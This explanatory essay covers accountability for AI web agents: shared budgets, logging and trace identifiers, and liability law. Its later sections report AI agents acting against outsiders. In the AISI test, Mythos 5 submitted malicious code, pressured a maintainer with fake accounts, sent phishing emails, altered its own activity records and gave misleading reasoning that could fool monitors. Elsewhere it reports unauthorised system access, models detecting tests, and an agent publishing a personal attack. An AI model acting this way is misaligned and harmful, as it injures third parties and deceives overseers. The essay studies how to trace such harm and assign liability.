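Even if a hotel knows it is dealing with an AI agent, it doesn't know what else the agent has bought. The Singapore trip could therefore reach $950, although the airline's $520 charge and the hotel's $430 charge were each well under the $900 limit.

### Who can keep the total

The agent's software can add up the prices because it handles both orders. A payment provider can do so if both charges pass through it. A digital wallet that kept the total would work like this:

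1. The wallet starts the trip with $900.
2. The airline asks for $520. The wallet sets this amount aside before it approves the payment, which leaves $380.
3. The hotel asks for $430. The wallet compares this with $380 and refuses.

The wallet has to set the money aside first because an agent can place two orders at the same moment. If the wallet compared each price with $900 and updated the balance afterwards, both payments would go through. The wallet also has to separate charges for the trip from charges for groceries. If the user pays for the flight with one card and the hotel with another, neither bank can calculate the total. Many hotels charge guests when they leave, so the refusal might come at the reception desk in Singapore, weeks after the user paid for the flight.

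The user could avoid the need for a shared total by dividing the budget in advance, for example into $550 for the flight and $350 for the hotel. Because these limits add up to $900, the total cannot exceed that amount, even if a different bank applies each limit. But this rules out some good combinations, such as a $480 flight and a $410 room, which together cost only $890 but exceed the hotel limit. Somebody also has to choose the split before seeing any prices.

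### Totals that nobody keeps

Personal data is harder to control than money because there is no budget to check it against. Suppose the airline has the traveller's date of birth and sex, the hotel has their home postcode, and both companies later sell their records with the names removed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that these three facts could single out 87% of people in the United States. Each company asked only for what it needed, and the harm comes when a third company combines the records. The agent operator could keep a list of what its agent has told each site, but it can't know what data brokers already hold, so it can't tell which further fact would identify the traveller.

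Nobody keeps a total of refundable bookings, so hotels can appear full when thousands of agents each hold several rooms. A booking platform can count the rooms a traveller holds through it, but not a room the agent booked directly with a hotel. An operator can count its own agents' bookings, but not those the traveller makes through another company's agent. Payment providers can't count bookings if the hotels take no money until arrival. Hotels allow for cancellations by overbooking, based on past cancellation rates. This stops working if a new feature in a popular agent doubles the cancellation rate within a week.

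A rule attached to one hotel's booking service can't single out travellers who hold rooms at several hotels. Suppose two travellers send the hotel identical requests, one with no other booking and the other already holding rooms elsewhere. If the hotel has no record of either, any rule that uses only the request and the hotel's own records must treat them alike. The hotel can demand a deposit from everyone, but this also penalises the traveller who wants only one room. To tell the two apart, it needs outside information, such as the shared certificates that Charpenay and colleagues describe.

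### Tracing an action afterwards

When nobody can prevent a harm, the people affected have to work out what happened from records. Each party typically keeps a different part:

| Who keeps the record | What it usually contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | The instruction, receipts and, for a local agent, the browser history | What an agent did in a cloud browser |
| The agent operator | The text or screenshots the model received, its output and each action | What the site did with the request |
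| The intermediary | The time, network address, page and any signature | The user's instruction and the agent's reasons |
| The site | The login, order, price and payment | Whether a person or an agent placed the order, and within which limits |
| A second agent | Its messages, its inputs and the tools it used | What the first agent's user wanted |

To find out why the trip cost $950, an investigator could start with the hotel's order number, which should appear in the hotel's records, on the user's receipt and in the operator's log. If the agent signed its request, the investigator can use the signature to trace the request from the hotel's server to the operator. If there was a mandate, it shows the limits the user approved.

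The operator's log should then show what the model received just before it paid. If the $900 limit was missing, the operator's software had dropped it. If the limit was there, the model failed to follow it, and the input may contain a planted instruction that explains why. These causes implicate different parties, so the log helps determine who is liable as well as what to fix.

An investigator can lose the trail at several points. If the agent ran in the user's own browser, the hotel's record may look like an ordinary customer's visit. The operator may have deleted its log before anyone complained, or may be in a country where the investigator cannot demand the log.

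The hotel's agent is another weak point. Suppose it first offered the room at $370, which would have kept the trip to $890, and then raised the price to $430 "after checking availability". The user's agent has a copy of that message but can't tell whether the hotel's agent checked, because the Agent2Agent protocol lets it hide its inner workings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that businesses will need fuller activity records and audit trails than the protocol guarantees. They also leave open how to diagnose a failure between agents when the recorded status of a task doesn't explain it.

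### Common identifiers and logs

Companies already trace requests through their own systems by attaching a number that each program passes to the next. A W3C standard called Trace Context defines a header for this:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The long number identifies the whole task, and the shorter one after it identifies a single step. If the agent sent the same long number to the airline and the hotel, an investigator could immediately match their records. But so could the two companies and anyone who obtained their data. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but shares this concern about privacy.

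An operator could reduce this risk by calculating a different number for each site:

ID(site) = HMAC(k, task ‖ site).

Here k is a secret key, ‖ joins the two pieces of text, and HMAC is a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The sites can't match their numbers, but the operator can match them in a dispute.

That leaves the operator in control of the evidence, although it may be the party at fault. A hash chain makes it harder for the operator to rewrite its log. Each entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

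hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

An operator that regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body can't later change an earlier entry without producing a mismatch. The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the operator wrote it, or that the operator recorded everything.

Few operators publish enough for outsiders to judge their records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey led by Leon Staufer of Cambridge University, examined 30 widely used agents under 45 headings each. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that some of the largest gaps concerned how operators monitor their agents and how agents identify themselves online. heise online's *AI agents* adds that the companies behind 25 of the 30 agents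 had published no results from internal safety testing.

The AI Agent Index website lists only ChatGPT Agent as signing its requests, though Google and Meta have since begun to sign some of theirs. A hotel can't tell whether an operator that publishes nothing keeps good logs.

An operator can overlook an incident even if it has kept its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that should have had no Internet connection but did, because of a configuration error. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with Internet access, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts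 and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

A common format for incident reports would make it easier to compare such cases across companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published one for AI in 2025, but using it is voluntary, and operators can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, acted against real people and organisations that had no connection with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' task was to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left Internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber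 misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs using its model were affected.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The Record reports that the agent also sent phishing emails to real developers. AISI (2026) wrote in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

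AISI had the most opportunities to stop this. It could have restricted Internet access, watched the runs as they happened, or told the agents not to target outsiders. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed them only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It has since tightened its controls and is introducing live monitoring. Anthropic's filters might have blocked some of the actions if they had been on. GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind, but by then the maintainer, who knew less about the situation than any of these organisations, had already stopped the code. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

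Companies offer the models to the public under different conditions, so the numbers do not show how often a shopping agent would do something similar. However, the problem extends beyond one model. In AISI's own follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, and six of the models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer Anthropic models did so rarely or never, but they also more often recognised that their behaviour was being tested, so their better results may not carry over to ordinary use.

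The incident also shows how hard it would be for a victim to trace an agent. AISI could start from its own systems and follow the traffic outwards. The maintainer had only the names of fake accounts, and Tor would have hidden where the agent's traffic came from. One agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used, so an account did not always belong to just one agent. After people questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a reliable log has to be kept somewhere the agent can't change it.

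Records of a model's reasoning should also be read with caution. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, for reasons that did not support this claim. A monitor, or an investigator reading the log months later, could miss the attack by accepting that explanation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar unnoticed behaviour.

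### Who should pay

The maintainer had no contract with AISI or Anthropic and had not agreed to take part in a test. People in this position have to rely mainly on tort law, which covers wrongs even between people who have no contract. In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused foreseeable damage. AISI did not anticipate how far its agents would go, but an operator that repeated the set-up now would have trouble arguing that the damage was unforeseeable.

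Negligence law compensates people for injury and damaged property much more readily than for lost money alone. The maintainer lost some time and would probably have little to claim. Hotels with empty rooms would also struggle to recover their losses, because each guest cancelled within the agreed terms. The traveller's $50 depends mainly on the contract with the agent operator. But if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had destroyed other people's data, the losses could have been large and several parties might have been liable.

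The case for making users pay is that they chose the task and benefit from it. Employers already pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. Chaffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who use agents could also be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, for failing to supervise it or, if they have enough control over it, for any wrong it commits.

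This makes sense for a company that lets an agent run unattended on its own systems, but less for the traveller, who can't inspect the model and may be asleep while it works. The traveller is more like a customer of an independent travel agency, who is not normally liable for the agency's wrongs.

The operator has more control. It chooses the agent's tools and limits, keeps the log, and can correct a fault for all its users at once. It can also spread the cost of accidents through its prices.

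The closest decided case supports holding the operator liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. But the decision does not bind other courts, and because it concerned a company's statement to its own customer, it does not settle what an operator owes to people who are not its customers.

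Operators can object that some harm comes from users' requests or deceptive pages, and that no operator can foresee every combination. If operators had to pay for harm regardless of fault, small ones might leave the market. Chaffer and colleagues cite a related concern that even uncertainty about liability tends to favour large companies, which can afford the possible costs.

Other proposals would put the cost on the model's developer. Many operators build on the same few models, so a developer that reduces a harmful tendency protects far more people than any one operator could. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, move partly in this direction. They treat software as a product, so an injured person must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component, which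 could include a model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company does not, which would help a claimant who can't get the log.

These rules cover injury, property damage and the loss of private data files. They do not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so they exclude the extra $50 for the trip, the empty rooms and the pieced-together personal data.

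Developers can also fairly object that they don't decide what a finished agent can reach. In the July test, AISI chose to connect Mythos 5 to the Internet and to run it without Anthropic's filters. American courts have barely begun to deal with claims against developers for harm their AI systems cause. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a teenager who died after using a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to go forward. The ruling was preliminary, and the person harmed was a user of the product.

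Shared liability would spare the victim working out whose mistake mattered most. Some legal systems already let a person harmed by several parties recover the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. The GDPR applies this rule when several companies are responsible for the same unlawful use of personal data. The drawback is that victims will usually pursue the richest party, which then has to prove the others' shares from logs it may not have.

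Even shared liability needs at least one known defendant who contributed to the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier could no longer tell which company had made it, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to market share. Hotels left with empty rooms after agents made multiple bookings could try a similar argument against the main agent operators. It would probably fail, because the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas agents behave differently from one another and some operators may forbid multiple bookings.

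Compulsory insurance is another way to pay victims first and settle fault later. In Britain, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Insurers could also charge less for agents with spending limits and good logs. However, they have little data for setting prices, and some have begun to exclude AI from general business policies. Most agents also lack anything like a car's number plate, which victims can use to trace the insurer.

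Operator liability backed by insurance seems to be the best starting point for Web agents. The operator would have a right to recover from a developer whose model was defective or a user who gave a harmful instruction. Operators can set limits on an agent before anything goes wrong, and they have the most complete record of its actions afterwards. A victim is also more likely to find the operator than to find an individual user.

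### Agents with no identifiable operator

Sometimes the victim can't find an operator either. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their own computers, so OpenClaw's developers don't necessarily know who is using it, and no central operator holds the agent's log.

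A victim could still ask the companies that the agent depended on who ran it. The code-sharing site has an account record, and a company that hosted the attack may have a customer's payment details. If the agent used a commercial model, the model's developer may be able to trace the account that was used. The developer would have no such account to trace if the person ran the model on their own computer, and the other companies' records may not identify the person if they signed up under a false name.

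Chaffer and colleagues propose giving each agent a permanent identifier that its owner cannot transfer or discard. They worry that a person whose agent causes harm could otherwise abandon the agent's identity and continue with the same model and money under a new name. They compare agents to ships, which courts have long been able to hold liable even when the owner is distant or unknown.

A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay the victim, but a seized copy of an agent is worth almost nothing. An identifier would therefore help victims get compensation only if it led to a responsible person, an insurance policy or money held as security. The people most likely to cause harm would have the least reason to register, so sites would have to refuse all unregistered agents, including harmless ones that people run at home.
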